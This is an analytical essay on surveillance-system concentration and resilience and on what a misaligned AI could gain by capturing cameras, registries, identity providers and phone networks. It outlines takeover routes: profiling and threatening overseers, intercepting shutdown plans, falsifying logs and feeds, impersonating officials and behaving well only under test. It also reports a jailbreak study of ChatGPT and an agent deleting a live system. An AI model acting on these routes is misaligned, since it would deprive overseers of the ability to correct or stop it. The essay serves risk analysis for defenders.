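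Cancelling contracts with Flock will not necessarily reduce concentration. Some cities that left the company, such as Denver, have signed with Axon, which is best known for police body cameras, according to NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*. Flock's chief executive told NPR that the company would add seven times as many customers this year as it had lost. If a quarter of Flock's cameras went to Axon, Flock would still have about 60 per cent of the total, and the number of vendors needed to reach half the coverage would still be one.

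The terms of the new contract may matter more than the vendor. Denver's deal with Axon shortened retention from 30 days to 21, restricted sharing and barred federal access. Stanley thinks the city could probably have obtained the same terms from any vendor. Axon also requires each department to agree individually to share data, and it offers local storage, so a network of the same size could be much harder to search from one place.

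### Other cameras

The market for security cameras in general is less concentrated than the market for plate readers. JVSG, whose software helps installers plan camera systems, ranked the makers of 335,627 cameras that its users chose for projects in the first half of 2026. Hikvision of China had 23.3 per cent, Axis had 13.5, and Dahua and Hanwha Vision had about 10 each, according to a&s Adria's *JVSG*. It takes the top four makers to reach half the total. The figures cover cameras selected by designers using one tool, rather than cameras installed, and they give a camera in a bakery the same weight as one in an airport. The database of Omdia, a market research firm, has regional shares by revenue, but that measure gives more weight to makers of more expensive cameras.

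Shares of new sales can also change quickly while the installed cameras remain in place. Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026) reported that Hikvision confirmed in December 2026 that it would stop supplying cameras to the American market after years of federal restrictions. A buyer who still has Hikvision cameras needs to know who will fix their security flaws. Removing a distrusted supplier can also make the rest of a market more concentrated. If the 30 per cent vendor in the worked example left and the other two took over its customers in proportion to their size, the score by supplier would rise from 4,600 to about 7,550.

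Recent sales figures for China cover household cameras. The research firm RUNTO counted 25.54 million sold in the first half of 2026, and four brands took 41.4 per cent of online sales by value, according to 凤凰网's *中国消费级监控摄像头最新排名* (2026). Xiaomi led with 12.6 per cent, followed by Ezviz with 10.6 and Hikvision with 10.4. But Hikvision controls Ezviz, and their combined share is 21 per cent. Treating them as one company raises the four brands' contribution to the index from about 440 to about 660, so calculating the index from a market table without checking ownership can understate concentration.

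Household camera sales are a poor guide to the state's own cameras. A 2015 Chinese government plan aimed for public video surveillance to cover all key areas and share its footage across one connected network by 2020. If local police achieved that, the number of camera brands would matter little, because an official with access to the shared platform could search footage from every brand at once. Neither the plan nor market shares show whether police met the goal.

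### Communications and identity

In communications, concentration depends heavily on which layer one measures. For rented cloud computing, Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of worldwide revenue at 29 per cent, Microsoft's at 20 and Google's at 13 in the third quarter of 2025. The top two together hold 49 per cent, so it takes three companies to reach half the market. Content-delivery companies, which pass web traffic between a site and its visitors, form a separate layer. Cloudflare, one of the largest, handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. A police database might run on Amazon's computers and be reachable only through Cloudflare, so a failure at either company would cut off its users.

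Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents. They have many owners, but several cables may lie in the same narrow stretch of water. In September 2025, cuts to cables near Jeddah slowed the internet in India, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates at the same time. A table of owners would not show this risk, so it also needs a column for physical routes. Starlink's satellite internet has the opposite pattern. Its thousands of satellites are about as physically dispersed as equipment can be, but one company operates them and updates their software.

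India's Aadhaar registry is the extreme case among identity systems. A single authority runs it for more than 1.3 billion people, so its concentration score by controller is 10,000. Its central database spans two data centres, in Bengaluru and Manesar, which protects it against a fire at one site, but the same authority controls both.

The US federal government has been connecting databases that used to be separate. In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data. Later that year, the Department of Homeland Security linked SAVE, its tool for checking citizenship and immigration status, to Social Security records so officials could look people up in bulk by Social Security number. As with Flock's national search, the records can remain in two places after such a link, so a count of data stores would not change even though one query now reaches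 both.

Companies such as Okta and Microsoft sell login services to many thousands of employers. A provider's worldwide market share matters less to an individual buyer than how much that buyer relies on the provider. A hospital whose 40 applications all rely on one login provider scores 10,000 for logins, even if that provider has a tiny market share.

The scores below use the shares given above. Where a ranking covers only the largest companies, the lower score applies if the other firms are all very small, and the higher score applies if they are as large as the ranking allows.

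| What the shares count | Index | Fewest parties for half |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plate readers on a volunteer map, US, by supplier | 6,490–6,870 | 1 |
| Cameras chosen in JVSG's design tool, worldwide, by maker | 920–1,330 | 4 |
| Household cameras sold online, China, by company | 660–1,100 | At least 5 |
| Cloud computing revenue, worldwide, by provider | At least 1,410 | 3 |
| People enrolled in Aadhaar, by controller | 10,000 | 1 |

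### Removing parts at random and on purpose

Concentration scores show who holds a system's parts, but not what happens when some of them fail. To test resilience, an analyst removes parts from a model of the system, first at random and then starting with the most important, and measures what still works.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links (*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, 2000). They placed the links in the first network at random, so most nodes had about the same number. They grew the second by adding nodes one at a time, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a "scale-free" network, in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many.

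They measured each network's diameter, defined as the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes. When they removed 5 per cent of the scale-free network's nodes at random, the diameter did not change, because nearly all of those nodes had few links. When they removed the 5 per cent with the most links, the diameter doubled. In the evenly linked network, the choice of nodes made little difference.

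The evenly linked network broke into small pieces after losing about 28 per cent of its nodes, whether at random or starting with the most linked. The scale-free network broke up after losing 18 per cent when its hubs were removed first, but under random removal it only shrank as single nodes dropped off.

The researchers then tested a map of the real internet with 6,209 nodes, each an autonomous system, meaning a network run by one organization, such as an internet provider or a university. Removing 2.5 per cent of the nodes at random had no effect on the diameter, while removing the 2.5 per cent with the most links more than tripled it. When they removed nodes starting with the most linked, the map broke up after about 3 per cent were gone, or fewer than 200 networks.

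Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, objected that the physical internet is not built this way. A router can handle only so much data per second, so a router with many connections must keep each of them slow. Long-distance cables are expensive, so engineers combine traffic onto a few fast ones. Core routers therefore have a few very fast links, and the routers with many links are at the edge, where they connect homes and offices. Abilene, an American academic network that published its full design, had a sparse mesh of fast links between routers in 11 cities, with no hubs in its backbone. Losing a heavily connected router at the edge would cut off few people besides its own users.

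Doyle and colleagues drew several small networks whose routers had the same numbers of links but different arrangements. One put the best-connected routers in the middle, as in a scale-free network, and another imitated Abilene. With realistic limits on the routers, the Abilene-like design carried about 118 times as much traffic as the hub design. They then removed the routers whose loss did the most damage, one after another, and even after substantial damage the Abilene-like design outperformed the undamaged hub design.

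They measured the difference by multiplying the link counts of the two routers at the ends of each connection, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the largest possible sum. The resulting score is at most 1 and is high when well-connected routers link to one another. The hub network scored 1.0 and the Abilene-like one 0.34. A deliberately bad network, strung along a chain of routers, scored 0.33, so a low score does not guarantee a good design.

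Part of the disagreement between the two papers arises because Albert and colleagues mapped organizations' networks, while Doyle and colleagues mostly described the routers and cables inside them. A network researcher posting as sgorman1 (2005) on a mailing list for network operators accepted that the scale-free model had failed, but had not seen anyone refute the earlier measurements of what happens when hubs go down. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* later tested three maps of organizations' networks and found that robustness depends on more than the distribution of links, such as whether well-connected nodes link to one another.

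To find out how fragile a camera network or registry is, an analyst has to remove a box from its diagram and trace what still works, because the presence or absence of one busy box in the middle is not proof either way. In the worked example, losing 5 per cent of the towns at random removes 5 per cent of the cameras. Losing the largest vendor removes 60 per cent, and losing a vendor chosen at random removes 33 per cent on average.

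### Four accidental failures

Recent outages offer a check on such models, since nobody planned them and the companies explained afterwards what had gone wrong.

| Failure | Cause | Reach | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | About 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate | Update withdrawn in 78 minutes; about 97 per cent of machines back after six days |
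| Starlink, 24 July 2025 | Failure of software that runs the core network | Customers around the world | About 2.5 hours |
| Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025 | An automation fault erased the internet address of a database service in Virginia | Many services that relied on that region, including Signal, Snapchat and Ring cameras | Address restored in under 3 hours; full service in about 15 |
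| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A database change doubled the size of a file that went to every server, and the servers' software crashed | Websites around the world, including X and ChatGPT | Mostly within about 3 hours; fully within 6 |

All four failures began in software or its settings, not with physical damage to a site. Amazon spreads each region over several separate data centres, but that didn't help because they all used the same address for the database. Starlink's customers lost their connection even though thousands of satellites were still working. A buyer who asks only how many sites a system has will miss this kind of shared dependence.

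A supplier's share can greatly understate how much depends on it, as CrowdStrike's failure showed. The 8.5 million machines affected were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, and a supplier with a 1 per cent share adds only one point to the index. But CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It would make sense to weight each part of a surveillance system by what depends on it, so that the server that checks every officer's login counts for more than a camera in a car park.

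The recovery times also differ because a central fix is fast only if it can still reach the affected machines, which matters after a loss of control. Cloudflare could fix its fault by sending a good file to its own servers. CrowdStrike also withdrew its update centrally, but computers that had already crashed could not download the correction, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand.

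Many Cloudflare customers also could not log in to the control panel where they might have routed their traffic around the company, because the login page depended on a Cloudflare service that was down too. This lockout was accidental and lasted a few hours, but an AI that had captured such a service could lock customers out deliberately and for longer. Owners therefore need a way to reach their controls that does not depend on the system they are trying to control.

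### Resilience cuts both ways

Resilience is usually a virtue because we usually want the system to keep running. Doyle and colleagues distinguish between components that "fail off", which disappear from the network, and components that "fail on", which keep working but do harm. The internet handles the first kind of failure very well because its protocols detect missing components and route data around them. Doyle and colleagues consider it extremely fragile to the second kind, such as viruses and hijacked machines, which exploit the same mechanisms that make it robust.

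A captured surveillance network would still be running, and its redundancy would help the captor. The police investigation after the shooting at Brown University in December 2025 gives an idea of how much redundancy such a network can have. According to Gioino, the police in Providence searched the records of more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the suspect's car had passed them 14 times in about two weeks. If half the cameras had been broken, and each sighting had an independent even chance of being lost, the chance of losing all 14 would have been 1 in 16,384. Even if each sighting had a 90 per cent chance of being lost, the police would have had a 77 per cent chance of retaining at least one. Repeated passes by the same camera are not independent, so these figures somewhat overstate the searcher's chances, but they show why unplugging cameras one by one does little to hide anybody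 until most of them are gone.

Running a system at several data centres can make it less likely to fail but harder to shut down. Suppose a system runs at three sites, any of which can carry the whole load, and each is out of service 1 per cent of the time. If the sites fail independently, all three are down together only one-millionth of the time, so the system is down 10,000 times less often than it would be with a single site. Now suppose an AI has captured the system and defenders must cut the power, with an independent 80 per cent chance of success at each site. They would have an 80 per cent chance of stopping the system if it ran at one site, but only a 51 per cent chance if it ran at three, because they would have to succeed at all of them.

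Such a system may still have a central command that stops all three sites at once, but it is useful only if the defenders still control it. Building a system to fail more often would be a poor solution, because every accident would harm hospitals and emergency services, while the capture might never happen. A buyer can instead ask for two figures in the resilience test. One is how much of the service survives the loss of its largest part. The other is how many sites people would have to reach, and how long that would take, to stop the system if it no longer obeyed its owner's commands.

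## Estimating what a misaligned AI would gain

The second premise in the case for decentralizing is that capturing a surveillance system would help a misaligned AI. A concentration score shows how much of the system an attacker could reach at once, but not what an AI could do with it. The gain is the difference that the system makes to the AI's chance of getting its way:

gain = chance of success with the system − chance of success without it

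A misaligned AI gains nothing from a surveillance system if the system would not change whether it wins or fails. One can estimate the added harm in the same way, by subtracting the damage the AI could do without the system from the damage it could do with it.

In a report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why an AI might want such a system. Power helps with almost any goal, so a misaligned AI that can plan usually has a reason to gain and keep it. The possible routes to power he lists include hacking, money, computing power, secrecy, human labour and automated infrastructure. He expects automated factories, vehicles, drones and power grids to be much easier for an AI to control than ones that need people to operate them. By the same reasoning, a camera network that sends its alerts to dispatch software would be more useful to an AI than one that sends them to a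 sergeant who decides what to do.

Carlsmith also stresses that seeking power is very different from getting it, and that success depends on the opposition an AI faces as well as on its abilities. Surveillance infrastructure would help an AI mainly in overcoming that opposition.

| Gain | Infrastructure it needs | Reading or altering? | Main effect on the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and profiling the people who could stop it | Cameras, plate records, registries, login and call records | Reading is enough | Control is harder to regain |
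| Anticipating their plans | Interception equipment, e-mail, call records | Reading is enough | Control is easier to lose and harder to regain |
| Falsifying what overseers see | Camera feeds, stored records, system logs | Altering | Control is easier to lose |
| Cutting overseers off or impersonating them | Identity providers, telephone networks | Altering | Control is harder to regain |
| Enforcing control afterwards | All of these, and some means of acting on alerts | Both | The loss does more harm and lasts longer |

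### What an AI could learn by reading

Few people can shut down a large AI system. They are the engineers with the right access, the managers who can tell them to use it, and perhaps some officials. An AI with an identity provider's logs could see which accounts had recently opened the shutdown controls. It could find each person's home address and relatives in a registry, and use license plate records to learn when they usually drove to work. It could then decide whom to persuade, bribe or threaten, or act when the people who could stop it were away.

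A misaligned AI could assemble much of a person's profile without capturing any surveillance infrastructure. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, points out that American federal agencies can legally buy bulk data that tie an anonymous social media account to a real person. Using the account once to log in to a delivery service may be enough to make the connection. Capturing a registry would therefore tell an AI less about a person's opinions and friends than capturing a camera network would tell it about the person's current location.

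Reading communications would give an AI advance notice of attempts to shut it down. Suppose a company needs six hours to assemble a team and cut the power at three data centres. An AI that learns of the plan from the first phone call has six hours to copy itself elsewhere, while one that finds out when the first site loses power has only until the team reaches the other two. Encryption would hide what people said, but an AI with call records could still notice that the head of security had phoned three data centre managers at two in the morning.

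Advance notice could also help an AI before anyone suspected it. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to get better at predicting which misbehaviour people will detect, and therefore to misbehave less where they would get caught. An AI that could read its testers' e-mail would have to guess less. It could behave well when it was being tested, and its developers might then give it more access.

A misaligned AI could also learn its opponents' plans without interception equipment. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that gradually earn protesters' trust and join their private message groups. A misaligned AI could use the same tactic, but the personas in Ball's scenario need months of posting history first, and a small team of engineers who know one another would be harder to infiltrate than a protest group.

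### What it could do by altering records

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which people finally lose control through falsified sensors. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the objective people train an AI to pursue is the one they want. In the story, AI systems run factories, investment funds and armies that nobody fully understands, so people judge them by results. When an AI cheats, people correct the measurement, train the systems on the corrected figure and add more checks. If somebody tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred other cameras can record it.

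In one scenario, cities need automated defences against drones that steal and kidnap, so they install still more cameras and bookkeeping systems, which AI designs and maintains. These systems work for a long time, but their underlying objective is that nobody should ever report a problem. Eventually machines plant flaws in the sensors, disrupt communications and destroy cameras too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize the data centres and replace the training data with data that always shows good news, so the measurements look perfect even though the people are dead or powerless.

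Christiano did not offer this story as his main forecast. He expects alignment to be somewhat easier, society to handle AI less competently and the outcome to be better. In a later discussion, he also thought that most plausible ways to corrupt sensors would involve intermediate stages, where a weaker AI could recognize the first hints of tampering.

Two years later, in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described these stages as a spectrum. At one end, an AI flatters the person grading it. Further along, it writes code that fools a test, then creates false logs, then compromises a server so that nobody can investigate remotely. These half-measures are mistakes from the AI's point of view if people eventually discover them and mark them down. Training might teach the AI to stop cheating, or to cheat only where nobody will find out, and Christiano did not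 know which was more likely.

The AI systems in his story attack the sensors because they want good readings. An AI with some other goal could leave most of the sensors alone. It would only have to stop people from fixing the problem, and a false picture of one data centre might be enough.

The hundred cameras in the story don't protect against a common-cause failure. If they all send video to the same cloud, an AI could alter the footage there. A town that buys more cameras from its existing supplier can therefore see more of the street, but it is hardly better protected against falsified video.

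Overseers with accurate information must still be able to act on it. An AI with an identity provider's signing key could lock them out, or use a director's real account to tell the shutdown team to stand down. The team could call the director to check, unless the AI also controlled the telephone network. Controlling both systems is therefore worth more to an AI than the sum of what each is worth alone. Ten people in one building could get around both by talking in person, but this would be much harder for people responding from companies in three countries.

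An AI might also take a system only to keep it from the defenders. Carlsmith recounts an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to lock away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers used the ramps to get past their barriers. Nobody had rewarded the hiders for controlling objects. The experiment involved a simple game and is weak evidence of how present systems would behave, but the same reasoning applies to taking over an identity provider that defenders need in order to revoke an AI's credentials.

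### Enforcement and the labour it used to require

An AI that had taken control would have to keep people from regaining it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose any realistic way to regain influence over their future. Surveillance infrastructure matters most for disempowerment, because the survivors could organize. An AI that wanted to keep them alive but powerless would need to notice when they did, as a human dictator would.

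Mass surveillance used to take an enormous number of people, and the expense protected most people from being followed, whatever the law allowed. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, a Yale Law Journal essay, Bankston and Soltani treated the cost of tracking somebody as a measure of that person's privacy. They found that following a suspect with a GPS device was 28 times cheaper than assigning officers, according to IAPP's *Tracking equipment keeps getting cheaper, study finds*. A covert car pursuit could cost up to $275, while tracking a phone cost as little as four cents an hour (Gizmodo's *It's Insanely Cheap for Cops to Track Your Cell Phone*).

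Now that collecting data takes little labour, the shortage is of people to read it rather than people to follow targets. James Ball, who worked on the Guardian's reporting of the Snowden documents, writes that the National Security Agency collected far more than it could analyse. When Congress asked what the programme had achieved, the agency could point only to catching a single $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. In an interview excerpted by New Savanna (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, recalled reading that one intelligence agency would need eight million analysts to process what it collected in a year. That figure is second-hand, and he could not recall which agency it was, but the same problem is easy to demonstrate with cameras.

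A million cameras produce 24 million hours of video a day. A person watching 20 screens for eight hours covers 160 of those hours, so watching everything would take 150,000 shifts a day. At $20 an hour, the wages would come to $24 million a day. Watching everything closely would take even more people, because nobody can follow 20 screens properly at once.

Google charges for its models by the token, the unit in which a model processes text and images. In August 2026 it charged $0.30 per million tokens of video for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models, and half as much for work that could wait. Google's *Media resolution* lists a frame of video at 70 tokens at the ordinary setting and 280 at the high setting, which is necessary for small details and dense text. At one frame a second and the ordinary setting, an hour of video is 252,000 tokens and costs about 7.6 cents at the full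 price. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API pricing* lists an older kind of product, which labels the objects in a video, at $0.10 a minute, or $6 an hour.

| Way of watching | Cost per hour of video | A million cameras for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Human watcher, 20 screens, $20 an hour | $1.00 | $24 million |
| Google Cloud label detection, list price | $6.00 | $144 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high detail | $0.30 | $7.3 million |
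| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ordinary detail | $0.076 | $1.8 million |
| The same, for work that can wait | $0.038 | $0.9 million |

These prices leave out storage, networks and the model's answers. A 100-token description of every minute would add about 1.5 cents an hour. The label detector would cost six times as much as the human watchers, but at the ordinary setting, a general model that can answer a question such as "did anyone leave by the back door?" now costs less than a tenth as much as they do. Costs may fall further, since PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* describes a mode that reduces the tokens for some tasks by up to 88 per cent.

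An escaped AI could not easily pay $1.8 million a day without attracting attention, and if it used stolen computers instead, they would have to process 70 million tokens a second. It would rarely need to analyze that much footage, since following 1,000 people with ten cameras each would cost about $18,000 a day. If the camera network already has its own analysis software and computers, an AI that takes over the network gets those too, and the owner pays to run them.

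The 150,000 watchers would have been a safeguard as well as a cost. Some would have realised what they were being asked to look for and refused, or told a journalist. Their work is the kind of human labour in Carlsmith's argument about automated infrastructure, and its disappearance probably matters more for an AI than for a government, which can at least recruit people. An AI would still need police officers who obeyed it, or enough robots to replace them, to make arrests. Without either, it could see resistance through a captured camera network but not stop it.

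### Know-how is no longer scarce

AI can also supply the labour of designing a surveillance system and connecting its parts. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested how much help the public version of ChatGPT would give. The 110 requests covered seven areas, such as planning camera networks, profiling individuals and writing monitoring software. Half were plain requests, and half were jailbreak prompts, which use tactics such as disguising a request as fiction or claiming official authority for it.

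Between March and May 2026, Hussain ran each request in a fresh session without logging in, and read every answer. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones, or 66 per cent overall. When Hussain put a short jailbreak text in front of the 22 plain requests that had failed, another eight succeeded. ChatGPT helped most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12) and least often with disinformation (8 of 18). Of the 40 helpful answers to disguised requests, 35 mentioned neither the rules nor a more private alternative.

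Hussain wrote and revised the 110 requests by trial and error against ChatGPT itself, so the percentages don't describe surveillance requests in general. One person graded the answers, although two AI judges agreed with the grades between 84.5 and 95.5 per cent of the time. Hussain did not compare the answers with what a web search would have found. He accepts that much of the information is probably available in manuals and forums, but argues that a chatbot adds risk by gathering the scattered pieces, fitting them to the user's circumstances and answering follow-up questions.

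ChatGPT's helpful answers are more relevant here than its refusals, which hardly matter because a misaligned AI wouldn't need permission to use what it knows. If a free chatbot could already outline a face-recognition system for 500 cameras, an AI capable of escaping its operators would surely know how to design one. It would still lack the cameras, the poles, the records and the access. The study therefore suggests that the infrastructure is now scarcer than the knowledge needed to design it, though it doesn't show that an AI could build or run any of the systems ChatGPT described.

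### Could it manage without them?

An AI capable of seizing a national camera network might also be able to build its own or take control without one. If so, it would gain almost nothing from seizing the network, and towns could choose their cameras without considering the risk of losing control of AI.

However, building a surveillance network takes different abilities from seizing one. A single stolen password might be enough to seize a network, while building one takes factories, vehicles and permission to dig up the pavement. If a crew can install four cameras a day, a thousand crews would need 250 working days to install a million. Carlsmith notes that large-scale manufacturing requires a lot of noticeable infrastructure, which is a problem for an AI that depends on secrecy. Tom Davidson's point about delay, from the debate over AI 2027, also applies here. If people could contain the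 AI within a month, a network that took a year to build would be no use to it.

An AI could not rebuild some things, however fast it worked. If it captured a five-year camera archive, it would immediately have a record of where people went last year, which it could not get by installing its own cameras today. An identity registry is even harder to replace, because its value comes from banks, employers and border guards accepting its records. An AI could not close anyone's bank account using a list of the population it had compiled itself, even if the list were perfect.

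The objection is stronger for cameras. Most people carry a phone with a camera, a microphone and a location sensor, and an AI that could break into phones might learn more from them than from fixed cameras. If a town removed its plate readers, the AI would lose only the advantage they have over the next-best source. That advantage may be small for tracking an engineer who takes her phone everywhere and larger for one who leaves it at home. A buyer should therefore ask what an AI would use instead, and whether the substitute would be slower, less accurate or easier to detect.

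The claim that an AI might win without any of this is harder to answer. Carlsmith says that an AI could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want to buy. In Christiano's talk, AI systems do most of the monitoring and law enforcement because people handed that work to them. Neither kind of AI would have to capture a surveillance system, because the system's owners would already have given it access. In these cases, existing infrastructure mostly affects how completely the AI could control people once it stopped cooperating, and how hard it would be for them to reverse the decision to hand over access.

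### How the gain depends on capability

A weak AI would gain little, because even if it got hold of a camera feed, it could not use what it saw in a plan or keep its access for long. The attempt might even leave it worse off, since breaking into a police system is likely to be noticed. Carlsmith calls such failures warning shots and would rather have them early, while people can still correct the AI and learn from what happened. He doubts that they would be enough, partly because penalizing an AI for the misbehavior people catch may only teach it to avoid getting caught.

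The gain is probably largest for an AI that can plan and hack well but lacks something else:

- **Time.** A captured network spares it the year it would need to install one.
- **Hardware.** The network's own computers can do the analysis.
- **Secrecy.** False logs and camera feeds can hide what it is doing, if it can get in unnoticed.

Suppose such an AI has a 10 per cent chance of keeping its freedom without a central identity provider, and a 30 per cent chance if it captures one. The gain is 20 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but an AI of roughly this kind no longer seems hypothetical, because in 2026 AI agents compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems before people stopped them.

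If an AI far beyond human ability would succeed 95 per cent of the time anyway, a captured system could add at most five percentage points to its chance of success. The AI might still prefer to use one, because it could win sooner or with less destruction, and it might want the registry after winning even if it had not needed it before. Carlsmith warns against assuming that every AI that is better than humans can do anything physically possible. There are many levels of ability between the two, and nobody knows at which level an AI would stop needing surveillance systems built by others.

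The estimate for a particular system therefore depends on which AI the buyer has in mind. A town's plate readers would mainly help an AI find people, and phones offer a substitute, so the gain may be modest even in the intermediate case. A national identity provider would help with nearly everything in the table, and an AI could not easily replace it. If the buyer thinks only weak or overwhelmingly strong AIs will ever escape, the gain is small for both the plate readers and the identity provider.

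## Judging how easily a system could be captured

A surveillance system is useful to a misaligned AI only if the AI can capture it, which could happen in three ways. The AI could hack in from outside. It could misuse access the owner had given it to do work inside the system. Or officials could transfer control, either by choice or because a new regime had taken over the state and its records. Strong passwords and prompt repairs make a break-in harder, but they don't stop an AI from misusing access it already has or officials from transferring control.

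People carried out the best-known captures of large surveillance systems. Those cases show how well such systems resist a capable intruder, but a buyer also has to ask whether an AI could capture one, and the answer changed substantially during 2026.

### Break-ins to interception systems

The most detailed account of a break-in is Prevelakis and Spinellis's *The Athens Affair*, which reconstructs one in Greece from parliamentary testimony and technical records. In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed software in three telephone exchanges of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, and later in a fourth. When one of about 100 chosen phones was in a call, the exchange sent a copy of the conversation to one of 14 prepaid phones, then sent details such as the location by text message. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the defence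 and foreign ministers, senior naval staff and peace activists.

Nobody has established how the intruders got into Vodafone's exchanges, though an employee may have helped them. Ericsson, the Swedish company that made the exchanges, supplied two pieces of software for lawful interception. The first copied calls inside the exchange. The second gave employees a screen for entering court orders and kept a list of them, which an auditor could compare with the taps that were running. Vodafone had not bought the second piece, but an upgrade in early 2003 installed the first anyway. The exchanges could therefore tap calls, but Vodafone had no list of orders to check the taps against.

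The intruders altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in an exchange so that they could start taps directly. They hid the list of targets in the software's own memory, and apparently changed the command that lists running programs so that it left theirs out. Ericsson had designed the exchange to accept repairs while running, because a restart would have cut off emergency calls. This made the exchange more resilient but also easier to capture, since the intruders could make all their changes without restarting it.

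The taps ran for about seven months, and Vodafone found them by accident. In January 2005 one exchange began to report undelivered text messages, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson reported the rogue software on 4 March, and four days later Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal. Prevelakis and Spinellis think this tipped off the intruders. Vodafone also lost evidence, including access logs it wiped during an upgrade. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million in 2006, and in 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a man they linked to American intelligence.

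Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States links to the Chinese state, broke into American carriers on a larger scale. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine hacked carriers. The hackers used known flaws in network equipment and poorly protected logins, and in one case an administrator's account gave them access to more than 100,000 routers. They took the call records of a great many people, especially around Washington, and the calls or messages of a much smaller number of political figures. An unnamed senior official estimated that the campaign had been going on for one to two years.

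Unnamed people first told the Wall Street Journal that the group had reached the carriers' interception systems. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had copied information covered by court-ordered requests. Such information can reveal whom the police are watching, so a spy service could learn which of its agents the FBI had found, and a misaligned AI could learn which of its human helpers were under suspicion. AT&T and Verizon said in December 2024 that they had secured their networks.

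In February 2026 abnormal log entries led the FBI to discover a breach of one of its own systems. The system was unclassified, but it held surveillance records, including the numbers that people under investigation had called or received calls from. The intruders got in through an internet provider's supplier. Reports that they worked for China rely on unnamed officials, and the FBI has not said publicly how long they were inside. As in Athens, the people responsible for surveillance did not fully control the equipment it depended on.

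### Break-ins to camera networks

In a 2025 audit, the US Justice Department's inspector general described how a hacker working for the Sinaloa drug cartel tracked an FBI official in Mexico City in 2018. The hacker picked out the official by watching people enter and leave the American embassy, then used the official's phone number to obtain call records and location data. The hacker also used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people the official met. According to the FBI, the cartel used the information to intimidate and, in some cases, kill potential witnesses and informants. The inspector general did not explain how the hacker got into the cameras, how long the access lasted or how it ended.

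On 28 February 2026, Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in an operation that used Tehran's own traffic cameras, according to SecurityWeek's *Iran Built a Vast Camera Network to Control Dissent*, which draws on an Associated Press investigation. The account of the cameras' role rests on two unnamed people, an intelligence official who knew about the operation and someone briefed on it. The person briefed said almost all of the city's traffic cameras had been hacked for years and their data sent to servers in Israel. Both said at least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound. Algorithms helped work out people's addresses, their routes to work and who was protecting them.

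In 2022 a group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran, and in September 2025 a senior member of the Iranian parliament said publicly that Israel controlled the cameras at the city's intersections. The intrusion therefore did not depend on staying secret. Iran had been warned and still failed to keep Israel out, perhaps because sanctions had left it with old equipment and pirated software.

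How much the cameras added is harder to determine. Amit Assa, a former officer of the Israeli security service Shin Bet, told the Associated Press that such operations also use undercover agents and bugged conversations, and that cameras are especially useful for confirming someone's identity. Israel might have found Khamenei without them. The cartel's hacker also combined cameras with phone records, so neither case shows how useful cameras would be to an attacker with no other source of information.

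### Access that the owner grants

An AI that works inside a system does not have to break in. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "institutional compromise" for cases in which an organization deploys an AI legitimately and the AI goes beyond what the organization intended. The paper treats this as a nearer-term priority than an AI that escapes and gathers resources for itself, because institutional compromise requires only abilities that AI systems already have.

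Bollinger and colleagues give an example from Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025, a coding agent assigned a routine bug fix decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. They say the agent was working as designed, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and not the AI. Both explanations can be true, since an agent with narrower permissions could not have deleted the live system. Nothing suggests that the agent was seeking power, so the outage is weak evidence about misaligned AI, but it shows how much harm one overly broad permission can allow.

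Suppose the office that runs an identity registry uses an AI agent to merge duplicate records. The agent needs permission to change or delete any record. A misaligned agent could use the same permission to erase an investigator's identity or create a false one for a helper. The database would accept the command because the login was genuine, and software that looks for intruders might not flag it.

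Access also tends to grow. Bollinger and colleagues conclude from 14 expert interviews and a review of earlier research that people supervise agents less closely as the agents prove useful, and gradually give them authority they never meant to give. Interviews can't show how often this happens. If it is common, a buyer who checks an agent's permissions only at installation will underestimate what it can reach two years later.

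Disconnecting a system from the internet does not solve this problem. The security engineer Paul Marrapese told the Associated Press that even sealed government camera networks are vulnerable to a single disloyal insider. An AI agent with administrator permissions is in the same position as that insider, and copies of it may be running in every office that bought the same product.

### Transfer of control

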